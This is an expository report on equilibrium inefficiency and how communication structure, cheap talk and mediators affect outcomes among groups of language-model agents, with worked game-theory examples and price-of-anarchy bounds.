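# Communication structure and equilibrium efficiency among AI agents

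## What is the gap between equilibrium and efficiency?

When several agents each pursue their own objective, they can settle into an outcome that is worse for the group than another they could have reached. Drivers who each take the quickest road can jam it, and hunters who distrust one another can all end up with less than if they had cooperated. Game theorists call the outcome that agents settle into an equilibrium, and they call it inefficient when the group could have done better. Companies and researchers now run groups of AI agents that bargain, share resources and divide up work. Each agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of a situation and chooses what to do. Whoever builds the group decides which agents can send messages to which others, and how much each one sees of what the rest are doing. These decisions make up the group's communication structure,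 which can affect both which outcomes are stable and which of the stable outcomes the agents reach.

### Payoffs, equilibria and two ratios

In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz describes a game as giving each agent a set of strategies and assigning each agent a payoff for every combination of strategies (one per agent). A payoff is a number the agent wants to be high. Traffic problems are more naturally described using costs, which the agent wants to be low.

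Whether a designer can choose the payoffs depends on the agent. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) distinguishes self-interested agents, whose interests a designer must take as given, from cooperative machines, whose individual utilities a designer can write so that their equilibria serve a common goal. Language-model agents don't fully fit either category, because an experimenter can write the payoffs into the prompt but can't guarantee that the model will pursue them.

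Welfare here is the sum of the agents' payoffs, and the efficient outcome is the one that maximises it. The sum is one possible measure of welfare. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, also consider an egalitarian measure, the payoff of the worst-off agent. The outcome that is best by one measure may not be best by the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Two agents who would both gain by switching together can therefore still be in equilibrium. The strategies may be definite choices (a pure equilibrium) or involve randomising (a mixed one). The definition does not cover how agents would reach an equilibrium, and Roughgarden and Tardos warn that a bound on the inefficiency of equilibria is much more meaningful if one expects players to reach one.

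A game can have many equilibria, so the measured loss depends on which one is used. The price of anarchy is how many times worse the worst equilibrium is than the efficient outcome, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Conventions for the ratio differ. Roughgarden and Tardos divide the equilibrium value by the optimum, which gives at least 1 for costs and at most 1 for payoffs. From here on, this report keeps both prices at or above 1 by dividing efficient welfare by equilibrium welfare when agents earn payoffs, and equilibrium cost by minimum cost when they incur costs. A published "1/2" for a game with payoffs therefore becomes 2, and a price of 1 means no loss.

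Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, introduced the worst-case ratio as the "coordination ratio" for agents who send traffic over parallel links. Papadimitriou renamed it the "price of anarchy" in 2001. They measured the load on the busiest link rather than the sum of delays. In their smallest example, two agents with one unit of traffic each choose between two links by tossing a coin. Neither agent can do better by changing strategy while the other tosses a coin. They choose the same link half the time, so the busiest link carries 1.5 units on average. A planner would assign one agent to each link, reducing that load to 1 unit.

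*The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues) argues for looking at the best equilibrium instead. It notes that agents in most networks are not wholly unregulated, because a protocol proposes a solution that each participant accepts or defects from. The best Nash equilibrium is then the best proposal from which nobody will defect. The price of stability therefore suits agents who can be offered a proposal, while the price of anarchy suits those with no way to agree on an equilibrium.

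### A hunt, a dilemma and a short cut

In a four-agent stag hunt, the agents choose simultaneously between hunting stag and hunting hare. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested language models on a game of this kind, and *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) adopted it with the following payoffs. An agent that hunts stag gets 10 if all four do and 0 otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 3.

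All four hunting stag and all four hunting hare are both equilibria, since an agent that switches drops from 10 to 3 in the first case and from 3 to 0 in the second. No other combination of definite choices is stable, because an agent hunting stag without all the others gets 0 and could get 3 by switching to hare. Equilibria in which agents randomise are no worse than the all-hare outcome, since any agent can guarantee itself 3 by hunting hare. Welfare is 40 in the best equilibrium and 12 in the worst. The price of anarchy is 40/12, or 10/3, and the price of stability is 1. A game like this, in which the efficient outcome is an equilibrium but agents may settle on a worse one, is a coordination game.

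In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns an agent one more than cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Total welfare is 2 in this equilibrium and 4 in the efficient outcome, mutual cooperation, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 2. The game is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by an action that leaves the group worse off.

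*The Braess routing game.* In 1968, Dietrich Braess described how a new road can slow every driver down. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a version with 18 drivers, taken from an experiment with people in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009). Two routes lead from origin to destination. Each has one variable road, whose cost to each user is 10 times the number of users, and one fixed road, whose cost to each user is always 210. The variable road comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. With nine drivers on each route, each driver's cost is 90 + 210 = 300, and a driver who switched would have a cost of 310.

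A free bridge now connects the end of the upper route's variable road to the start of the lower route's, so a driver can use both variable roads and skip both fixed ones. Even with all 18 drivers on it, a variable road costs only 180, so swapping a fixed road for a variable one saves at least 30 no matter what the others do. (Goodyear and colleagues call the bridge route weakly dominant, but at these costs it is strictly dominant.) All 18 drivers therefore take the bridge, and each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360, which is 60 more than before the bridge opened. The total cost is 6,480.

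The efficient outcome takes a little algebra. Let *a* drivers use one variable road and *b* the other. The 18 drivers make 36 trips over priced roads between them, and every trip that is not on a variable road is on a fixed one, so the total cost is

10*a*² + 10*b*² + 210(36 − *a* − *b*).

The part of the total that depends on *a* is 10*a*² − 210*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 10 or 11, and the same holds for *b*. The minimum total is 5,360, with two to four drivers on the bridge. Since the equilibrium is unique, the price of anarchy and the price of stability both equal 6,480/5,360, about 1.21.

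The efficient outcome is not especially fair. With two drivers on the bridge and eight on each of the older routes, each bridge driver has a cost of 200 and each of the other sixteen has a cost of 310, which is 10 more than without the bridge. Each of the sixteen could cut its cost to 210 by switching to the bridge.

These ratios depend on where one puts zero on the payoff scale, so 1.21 for the routing game and 2 for the prisoner's dilemma do not show that the routing game is milder. Adding 10 to every payoff in the dilemma leaves each agent's incentives unchanged but lowers the ratio from 2 to 24/22, about 1.09. In the sample prompts that Goodyear and colleagues print from their routing experiment, an agent's payoff is 400 minus its travel cost. On that scale, each agent gets 40 at equilibrium and 100 from the even split without the bridge, and the ratio of efficient to equilibrium welfare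 is 1,840/720, or about 2.56, although the roads and the drivers' choices are the same as before. The ratios are useful for comparing outcomes of one game on one scale, and for proving bounds over a whole class of games measured the same way, but they are a poor guide to which of two unrelated games is worse. There is also no upper bound that holds for all games, since Roughgarden and Tardos note that the prisoner's dilemma can be made arbitrarily inefficient by making the outcome of mutual defection worse.

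### Where the loss comes from

In the prisoner's dilemma and the routing game, incentives cause the gap. The efficient outcome is not an equilibrium, so the price of stability is above 1. Even an agent that knew what the efficient outcome required would have an incentive to deviate from it.

The stag hunt has a price of stability of 1, meaning its best equilibrium is efficient, so all of the loss comes from settling on the bad equilibrium. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear that a partner will not cooperate, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed. A hare hunter facing three stag hunters earns 3 instead of the 10 it would get by hunting stag, so greed gives it no reason to defect.

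Fear that others won't cooperate can still be enough to prevent the efficient outcome, though. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others do so is at least 30 per cent. With one partner, that partner must hunt stag with a probability of at least 30 per cent. With three partners who decide independently, each must do so with a probability of about 67 per cent, and with nine, about 87 per cent. The same paper makes the general point that cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as the group grows.

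In many games, players can settle on a bad equilibrium, and even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Anshelevich and colleagues study *k* users who build a shared network and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. The worst equilibrium can cost *k* times the optimum. The best equilibrium costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the optimum, and in some networks it costs nearly that much. For 18 users, those factors are 18 and about 3.5. A good suggestion could move the users from the worst equilibrium to the best one, but reducing the cost further would require changing their incentives.

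The remaining source of loss is play that is not an equilibrium. The "price of anarchy" measures only the worst outcome in equilibrium, so the name can mislead, because play outside equilibrium can be worse. Suppose the agents have different expectations, and three hunt stag while one hunts hare. Welfare is 3, a quarter of the 12 they would get if they all expected the stag hunt to fail and hunted hare instead. The loss ratio is 40/3, or more than 13.

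Measured averages tend to combine losses from an inefficient equilibrium with losses from failing to coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou ran stag hunts among two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, and the agents averaged 17.9 without communication and 30.0 with it. The ratio of about 1.7 lies between the game's price of stability and its price of anarchy, but the game has no intermediate equilibrium. The average alone doesn't distinguish rounds in which everyone hunted hare from rounds in which some agents hunted stag unsuccessfully.

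Departures from equilibrium can also raise welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection has higher welfare than the equilibrium. In the routing game, drivers who stay off the bridge usually lower the total cost, although extreme crowding on an older route is worse than the equilibrium: if all 18 took the upper route, they would pay 390 each. Rapoport and colleagues found that paid participants converged on the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply. According to Goodyear and colleagues' tabulation, an average of 14.8 of the 18 took the bridge. For GPT-4o agents, the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending on how the prompt described earlier rounds. A group near the bottom of that range is not at equilibrium, and its drivers may well be better off as a result.

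### Talk, mediators and binding agreements

The mildest way to intervene is to let the agents talk. Cheap talk consists of messages that bind no one and leave the payoffs unchanged, and Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that nobody can verify them. Agents can always ignore such messages, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game therefore has an equilibrium in which they do, usually called a "babbling equilibrium". Cheap talk alone therefore cannot remove the all-hare equilibrium from the stag hunt. It can help agents reach the all-stag equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to believe its announcement of "stag" and act on it does best by hunting stag itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate achieves nothing between agents that care only about these payoffs, because defecting is better whether or not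 the other side believes the promise.

Some games fall between these cases because the players' interests partly conflict. In Farrell's example, two firms want to enter a market that has room for only one. Talk helps them sort out which one enters, but it cannot coordinate them completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore reject both slogans they find among economists, that communication generally leads to efficient equilibria and that talk is never credible because it is cheap.

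A mediator is a trusted third party that collects private messages and sends each agent a private recommendation, which the agent is free to disobey. In a correlated equilibrium, the recommended actions are drawn from a joint distribution, and each agent prefers to follow its recommendation when the others follow theirs. A communication equilibrium extends this to agents with private information, who must also prefer to report it truthfully. Such a mediator does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because no agent would follow a recommendation to cooperate.

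A delegated mediator can do more because it acts for the agents that let it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe one that offers to play on agents' behalf in a way specified beforehand, but cannot stop them from playing directly. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for the one that delegates if only one does. If both delegate, each earns 2. An agent that instead plays directly and defects earns 1, because the mediator then defects for the other agent. Joint delegation is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability falls from 2 to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 2, because if both agents play directly and defect, neither gains by being the only one to delegate. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study mediators of this sort that have different information. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023),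 in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a mediator alongside learning agents to maximise welfare, under constraints that encourage the agents to use it.

A binding agreement goes further and changes the game. If a contract binds both agents in the dilemma and fines a defector more than 1, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and the price of anarchy and the price of stability both drop to 1. The agents then need to trust whoever collects the fine, but not each other. The difficulty moves to an earlier stage, where each agent decides whether to sign.

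### Networks of action, messages and observation

"Network" has at least three meanings in this literature, and results about one do not carry over to the others. In the Braess game, agents act on a network of roads, which determines their payoffs. A new road can hurt everyone because it gives each driver a tempting new action, but this is no evidence that a new link for messages would hurt.

El Mir and colleagues represent the message network as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads the first's messages. They compare a broadcast network, where all four agents read everything, with a ring, where each reads only its two neighbours, and a star, where one hub reads everyone and the rest read only the hub. In all three, the payoffs still depend on all four agents' choices.

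The observation network is the graph of who sees whose past or current actions. In El Mir and colleagues' experiment, every agent sees what all the others did in earlier rounds, so this network is complete even when the message network is a ring. Gisches and Rapoport instead varied what people saw in the Braess game while keeping the roads fixed. Under public monitoring, each participant learned everyone's route choices and payoffs, while under private monitoring they learned only their own payoff. Aggregate route choices converged to equilibrium under both conditions.

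A message network also needs a protocol, which sets who sends messages, to whom, in what order and for how many rounds. El Mir and colleagues allow each agent one word before each choice, and all the agents send their words simultaneously, so none can reply until the next round. If the same four agents instead took turns arguing for ten rounds on the same broadcast network, there would be no reason to expect the same result.

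A language-model agent receives both messages and records of past actions as text in its prompt, so the two are less distinct for it than hearing and seeing are for a driver. The difference is that the experimenter's program writes the record, which is accurate in these experiments, while another agent writes the message and may be lying.

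## How much can talk or a mediator improve an equilibrium?

Non-binding communication can change only what agents believe about what the others know and what they are about to do. In some games that is enough to make better outcomes stable, but in others it achieves nothing. The best case is a mediator that all the agents trust and that aims only to raise welfare. The limit of communication is therefore how much this mediator can raise welfare when any agent may ignore its advice.

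### Private recommendations

Start with agents that have no private information. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution *μ* that everyone knows, then tells each agent its own part of the draw and nothing else. For a given agent, write *μ*(*s*, *o*) for the probability that the mediator recommends action *s* to it and the combination *o* to the others. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent, every recommendation *s* and every alternative action *t*,

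Σₒ *μ*(*s*, *o*) × [*u*(*s*, *o*) − *u*(*t*, *o*)] ≥ 0.

Here *u* is the agent's payoff, and the sum runs over everything the mediator might have recommended to the others. The bracket is the agent's gain from obeying instead of playing *t*. The sum includes only draws in which the agent hears *s*, so obeying must do at least as well as playing *t* on average, given what the agent learns about the others from hearing *s*. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, because its recommendations are independent and an agent learns nothing about the others from its own.

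Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974 with a two-by-two game in which a correlated equilibrium has higher welfare than every Nash equilibrium. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, use this version, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays *b*₁ | Column plays *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays *a*₁ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays *a*₂ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

(*a*₁, *b*₁) and (*a*₂, *b*₂) are both equilibria with a total payoff of 6. In a third equilibrium, each agent tosses a coin to choose its action, and the expected total is 5. The efficient outcome, (*a*₂, *b*₁), has a total of 8 but is not an equilibrium, since either agent could get 5 instead of 4 by switching.

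Now suppose the mediator chooses each outcome except (*a*₁, *b*₂) with probability 1/3. If Row hears *a*₁, it knows that Column has heard *b*₁, so it obeys and gets 5 instead of 4. If Row hears *a*₂, Column is equally likely to have heard *b*₁ or *b*₂. Obeying gives Row (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average, and switching gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so Row has no reason to disobey. By symmetry, neither does Column. The expected total payoff is (6 + 8 + 6)/3 = 20/3.

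The obedience constraints limit how often the mediator can recommend the efficient outcome, (*a*₂, *b*₁). Row follows a recommendation of *a*₂ only if *μ*(*a*₂, *b*₂) ≥ *μ*(*a*₂, *b*₁), and Column follows a recommendation of *b*₁ only if *μ*(*a*₁, *b*₁) ≥ *μ*(*a*₂, *b*₁). The efficient outcome can therefore be no more likely than either of the two pure equilibria, so its probability is at most 1/3 and the expected total payoff is at most 20/3.

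The gain depends on each player seeing only its own part of the mediator's draw. If the mediator announced the whole draw, Row would know when Column was about to play *b*₁ and would switch to *a*₁. A public coin toss between the two pure equilibria would be fair, but the total payoff would stay at 6.

Ashlagi and colleagues use two ratios to measure how much advice can improve welfare. The mediation value is the welfare of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best Nash equilibrium, here (20/3)/6 = 10/9. The enforcement value is the efficient welfare divided by that of the best correlated equilibrium, here 8/(20/3) = 6/5. Their product is the price of stability, 4/3, which measures the total loss at the best Nash equilibrium. Advice can recover the first factor of that loss, but recovering the second would take enforcement.

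### How large the gain can be

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value of a two-by-two game with non-negative payoffs never exceeds 4/3. Replacing the 5s in Aumann's game with a larger number *x* and the 4s with *x* − 1 gives a mediation value of 4*x*/(3(*x* + 1)), which approaches this limit as *x* grows. Slightly larger games have no such limit. In the last four rows below, each agent picks one facility, such as a server, and its payoff depends only on that facility and how many agents pick it.

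| Games with non-negative payoffs | Highest mediation value |
|---|---|
| Two agents, two actions each | 4/3 |
| Two agents, at least one with three or more actions | Unbounded |
| Three or more agents | Unbounded |
| Two agents choosing among facilities | At most 2 |
| The same, if crowding never raises a facility's payoff | 1 |
| Three or more agents choosing among facilities, same condition | Unbounded |
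| Any number of agents, two facilities, payoffs falling linearly with use | At most 1.618 |

"Unbounded" means that for any number, the class contains a game with a higher mediation value. Such games need not be common. The enforcement value is unbounded even for two-by-two games, because the total payoff from mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma can be arbitrarily small relative to the total payoff from mutual cooperation.

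A three-agent example shows how a mediator's advice works when agents crowd a resource. The first facility pays 24 to a lone user, 12 each to two users and nothing to three, while the second always pays each user 8. The best Nash equilibrium puts two agents on the first facility, for a total of 32. The efficient outcome puts only one there, for a total of 40, but then either of the other two would switch to get 12 instead of 8. Suppose the mediator picks at random, with equal probability, among the six assignments that use both facilities. If an agent is told to use the second facility, the probability that both others are on the first is 1/3. Switching would therefore give it 12 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 8, so it does no better than by following the advice. Expected total welfare rises from 32 to 36, so the mediation value is at least 9/8.

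The figures can be quite different for costs. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) uses earlier results on congestion games with linear costs, a class that includes the Braess game, to derive a mediation value of at most 1.015 and an enforcement value between 1.577 and 1.6. A perfect adviser can therefore cut the cost of the best Nash equilibrium in this class by less than 2 per cent.

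Mitsche and colleagues solve a game, named after a bar in Santa Fe, that shows when a mediator helps. Each person in a large population either goes to the bar or stays home at a cost of 1. Going costs *c* if the bar is empty. The cost falls to zero as the bar fills to its ideal crowd and rises again beyond that. If *c* is at most 1, the best mediator does no better than the best Nash equilibrium. If *c* is above 1, the mediator generally does better by telling everyone to stay home with some probability and otherwise sending a fixed share of people to the bar. The exception is when the bar is so large that the best plan is always to send everyone, which is already an equilibrium.

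In one example, staying home costs 1, and going costs 2.1 if the bar is empty, nothing if the ideal crowd of 90 per cent of the population goes, and 1 if everyone goes. The best Nash equilibrium costs each person 1. The best mediator tells everyone to stay home one time in twelve, and otherwise sends exactly 90 per cent. Someone told to stay doesn't know whether everyone else was told the same or the ideal crowd is going. The two possibilities are almost equally likely, and going would cost exactly 1 on average, the same as staying. The average cost falls to 0.175, against an optimum of 0.1, so the mediation value is about 5.7. The risk of finding the bar empty keeps the remaining tenth at home when the others go, but only because going to an empty bar is worse than staying home.

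Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, find the same pattern in another family of crowd games. In their example, joining yields 8*θ*(1 − *θ*) − 1 when a share *θ* of agents joins, and staying out yields zero. As the population grows, the payoff per agent shrinks to zero in every Nash equilibrium. The best mediator has nobody join 23 per cent of the time and otherwise has 65 per cent of agents join, slightly more than the efficient 60 per cent. This gives an average payoff of 0.41, compared with about 0.55 at the optimum.

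### Agents with private information

So far the mediator has had nothing to learn from the agents, but often each agent knows something the others don't, such as its costs. Game theorists call this private information the agent's type. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives a minimal example. Two agents each hold a random bit, and each earns 1 if its action matches the other's bit. Without communication, each is right half the time. If they tell each other their bits, both always earn 1. A mediator can help here only if it asks for the bits before making recommendations.

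Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, extended correlated equilibrium to mediators that also receive messages, and Roger Myerson's work of 1982 is the other usual reference. Each agent reports a type, the mediator draws recommendations from a distribution that depends on the reports, and each agent then acts. Let *t* be an agent's true type, *r* any type it might report, *o* the others' types, *a* the action recommended to it and *b* the actions recommended to the others. Let *q*(*o* | *t*) be its belief about the others' types, and let *δ* be any rule for replacing a recommended action with another. In a communication equilibrium, for every agent and every *t*, *r* and *δ*,

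Σ *q*(*o* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *b* | *t*, *o*) *u*(*a*, *b*; *t*, *o*) ≥ Σ *q*(*o* | *t*) *μ*(*a*, *b* | *r*, *o*) *u*(*δ*(*a*), *b*; *t*, *o*),

with both sums running over *o*, *a* and *b*. If *δ* leaves every recommendation alone, the inequality is a pure truth-telling constraint. If *r* = *t*, it is a pure obedience constraint. It also has to hold when an agent does both, lying to draw out a recommendation and then using that recommendation only as a clue to what the others will do. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, call this a double deviation.

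One round of reports and one of advice may look too simple. Perhaps the agents could do better by bargaining for ten rounds, or by conferring in pairs. The revelation principle rules this out. Take any protocol, however elaborate, and any equilibrium of it, and replace it with the following:

1. Each agent privately reports its type to the mediator.
2. The mediator works out how the old protocol would have run among agents of those types, including any coin tosses, and sends each agent the action it would have ended up choosing.
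3. Each agent plays that action.

An agent that lies in step 1 gets what it would have got under the old protocol by behaving as if it had a different type. It could have done that before, and in equilibrium it did not pay. The same goes for disobeying in step 3, where the agent also has less to go on, since it sees only an action and not the conversation that led to it. Honesty and obedience are therefore an equilibrium with the same outcome as before. It follows that if no communication equilibrium achieves an outcome, no protocol without enforcement can achieve it either. (Whether agents can manage without the mediator is a separate question, which depends on who can message whom.)

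The revelation principle assumes that agents lose no utility by reporting their types. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which each agent's type is a long string of bits and sending each bit reduces the agent's utility. In one equilibrium, the agents send only the first few bits and follow the mediator's advice. No mediator can make agents report their full types in equilibrium, because doing so always loses them more utility than it gains.

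*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows that the best communication equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time in games with several moves, whereas finding the best correlated equilibrium in these games is NP-hard under the usual definitions. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to whether the mediator remembers what it has learned.

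However, a mediator can achieve less when agents have a reason to lie to it. In an example from *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022), a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer will buy only if the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. The seller knows the quality and wants a sale either way. Nothing the seller says is credible, so the customer never buys. A mediator can't fix this, because the seller would always send whichever report made a sale more likely.

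Their theorem implies that a second informed party can help the customer, even if that party also wants a sale regardless of quality. Suppose the mediator recommends buying only if both parties report that the product is good. If it is bad and one party says so, the other can't bring about a sale by lying. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the customer buys only good products. This equilibrium is fragile because neither party loses anything by lying about a bad product, and both would gain if they lied together and the customer kept following the advice.

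Sometimes the need to make agents report truthfully rules out any useful communication. Dai and Merotto study firms that set prices for competing products, with a mediator that collects their private information and recommends prices. Welfare here means the firms' profit, so an improvement might well be collusion from the customers' point of view. If the firms' private information is about their costs, no mediator can change the outcome, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm wants a higher price for itself but gains less when rivals raise theirs, because it earns less on each sale. Firms would report honestly only if their rivals set prices that those rivals would not choose after hearing the mediator's recommendations.

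When the private information is about demand, a mediator can help if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator rewards honest reports with information. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals, but it sometimes learns that they all reported low demand too. Still, whenever sharing information could raise total profit, the best communication equilibrium does strictly worse than a mediator that already knew the firms' types could.

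### Old equilibria survive

The original equilibria remain when a mediator or cheap talk is added to a game. Babbling is still an equilibrium even when both sides would benefit from talking, because a sender whom everyone ignores has no reason to send informative messages, and listeners can safely ignore uninformative ones.

Farrell and Rabin describe a firm that must give a new worker either a demanding or an undemanding job. The worker's ability is equally likely to be high or low, only the worker knows which, and both sides want the job to fit. If the worker states her ability and the firm believes her, the expected total payoff is 3.5. In the babbling equilibrium, the firm ignores what she says and always offers the undemanding job, which has the higher expected payoff for the firm when it doesn't know her ability. The expected total is then 2. Farrell and Rabin call this equilibrium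 absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, but it still meets the definition of equilibrium. The mediation value therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it compares only the best equilibrium with a mediator and the best without one.

### What no message can change

The obedience inequality explains why advice fails in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Braess game. If action *t* is strictly better than action *s* whatever the others do, every bracket in the obedience inequality for *s* is negative, so the inequality can hold only if the mediator never recommends *s*. Private information and longer conversations don't change this, because messages affect an agent's choice only through its beliefs about the others, and *s* is worse than *t* under any belief. The mediation value is therefore 1 in both games, and the enforcement value equals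 the price of stability. This holds for a single round in which agents care only about the stated payoffs and nothing enforces what they say.

Even without dominant actions, some games have just one correlated equilibrium, which is then also the only Nash equilibrium. Rudov and colleagues give as examples standard models of competition between firms and almost all two-agent games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A mediator can't help in these games by coordinating actions, but it may still help by passing on private information, as with the firms that know their own demand.

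The main result concerns how many agents randomise. Suppose *n* agents each choose between two actions. There are at most 2*n* obedience constraints, so a correlated equilibrium can give positive probability to more than 2*n* + 1 combinations of actions only if it is an average of other correlated equilibria. If all *n* agents randomise independently, all 2ⁿ combinations occur. With three agents, that makes 8 combinations against a limit of 7, so the Nash equilibrium is an average of other correlated equilibria. Unless those equilibria all have equal welfare, at least one has higher welfare than the Nash equilibrium.

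Rudov and colleagues extend this to any number of actions. In almost all games, any Nash equilibrium in which three or more agents randomise has lower welfare than some correlated equilibrium. If at least 8 + log₂ *n* of the *n* agents randomise (18 out of 1,000), some correlated equilibrium makes every agent better off. When only two agents randomise, or none do, the answer depends on the game. For example, correlation can improve on the pure equilibria of Aumann's game, but not on the equilibrium of a stag hunt in which everyone hunts stag.

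The result is weaker than it may sound, because the better correlated equilibrium can be another Nash equilibrium. The four-agent stag hunt has an equilibrium in which each agent hunts stag with a probability of about 67 per cent. This is inefficient, as the theorem suggests, and the agents would do better if they all hunted stag. They don't need private recommendations to do that, only a reason to believe that the others will too.

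### When is a stated intention credible?

An agent can sometimes give others reason to expect an action just by announcing it. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such announcements. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma, because the speaker would defect even after being believed and wants to be believed whether or not the message is true. "I'm going to the Italian place" passes both between friends who only want to eat together. Farrell and Rabin consider messages that pass both tests highly credible.

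Credible messages can still conflict. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues, and each announces their own favourite. Both announcements pass the tests for credibility, but they don't determine where the two will meet. A mediator could toss a coin for them. Farrell and Rabin expect ordinary talk to turn into haggling that may use up much of the gain.

A message that passes only the first test is a harder case. Aumann raised it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a stag hunt in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, since he gets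 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. On Aumann's view, the announcement therefore conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring about the stag hunt.

The objection depends on the one extra point a player gets for hunting rabbits alone. In the four-agent game that El Mir and colleagues gave to language models, a rabbit hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. If talk works in that game, it may still fail in Aumann's.

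*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) shows that even a small temptation can matter once agents have private information. Two firms each decide whether to invest. An investing firm earns a gross return of 100 if both invest and nothing if it invests alone. Investing costs 90, except that with probability 1/5 the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it never invests. Only the first firm knows its own cost. Without talk, the second firm would expect at best 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing, so neither invests.

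Now suppose that each firm's investment also costs the other firm 1. A high-cost first firm then prefers that the second stay out, so it has no reason to hide its cost. In one equilibrium, the first firm reports its cost truthfully, and both firms invest whenever that cost is low. If each firm's investment instead benefits the other by 1, joint investment is worth more to both, but the same benefit gives a high-cost first firm a reason to claim that its cost is low. The second firm therefore can't trust the claim, and no equilibrium has any investment.

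Experiments with people in games without private information have not settled the dispute. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's conjecture and found that participants coordinated well when they sent their message before choosing their action, which favours Farrell and Rabin. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found support for Aumann. Agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what their opponent chose, and even informative messages did not always lead to the better equilibrium.

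## Do price-of-anarchy guarantees hold when agents communicate?

A mediator can make both better and worse equilibria possible. In Aumann's game, the best mediator mixes the efficient outcome with the two pure equilibria. A worse one mixes those equilibria with (*a*₁, *b*₂), where both agents get 0, choosing each of the three outcomes with probability 1/3. If Row hears *a*₁, Column is equally likely to have heard *b*₁ or *b*₂, so Row gets (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 by obeying and (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 by switching. If Row hears *a*₂, Column has heard *b*₂, so Row gets 1 by obeying and 0 by switching. Row therefore has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither does Column. Average welfare is (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4, compared with 5 in the worst Nash equilibrium, so the price of anarchy rises from 8/5 to 2.

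A bound proved only for Nash equilibria may therefore fail once agents communicate. Many known bounds still hold, because their proofs use only a small part of the definition of Nash equilibrium.

### The smoothness argument

Tim Roughgarden isolated the step that these proofs share in a condition called smoothness. Take a game with costs. Let *x* be the combination of actions that the agents play, and let *y* be any other combination, such as the efficient one. Write *C*(*x*) for the total cost, *C*ᵢ(*x*) for agent *i*'s share of it, and *C*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) for agent *i*'s cost if it alone switches to its action in *y*. The game is smooth, with numbers *λ* and *μ* < 1, if for every *x* and *y*

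Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) ≤ *λC*(*y*) + *μC*(*x*).

If *x* is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by its own switch, so

*C*(*x*) = Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) ≤ *λC*(*y*) + *μC*(*x*).

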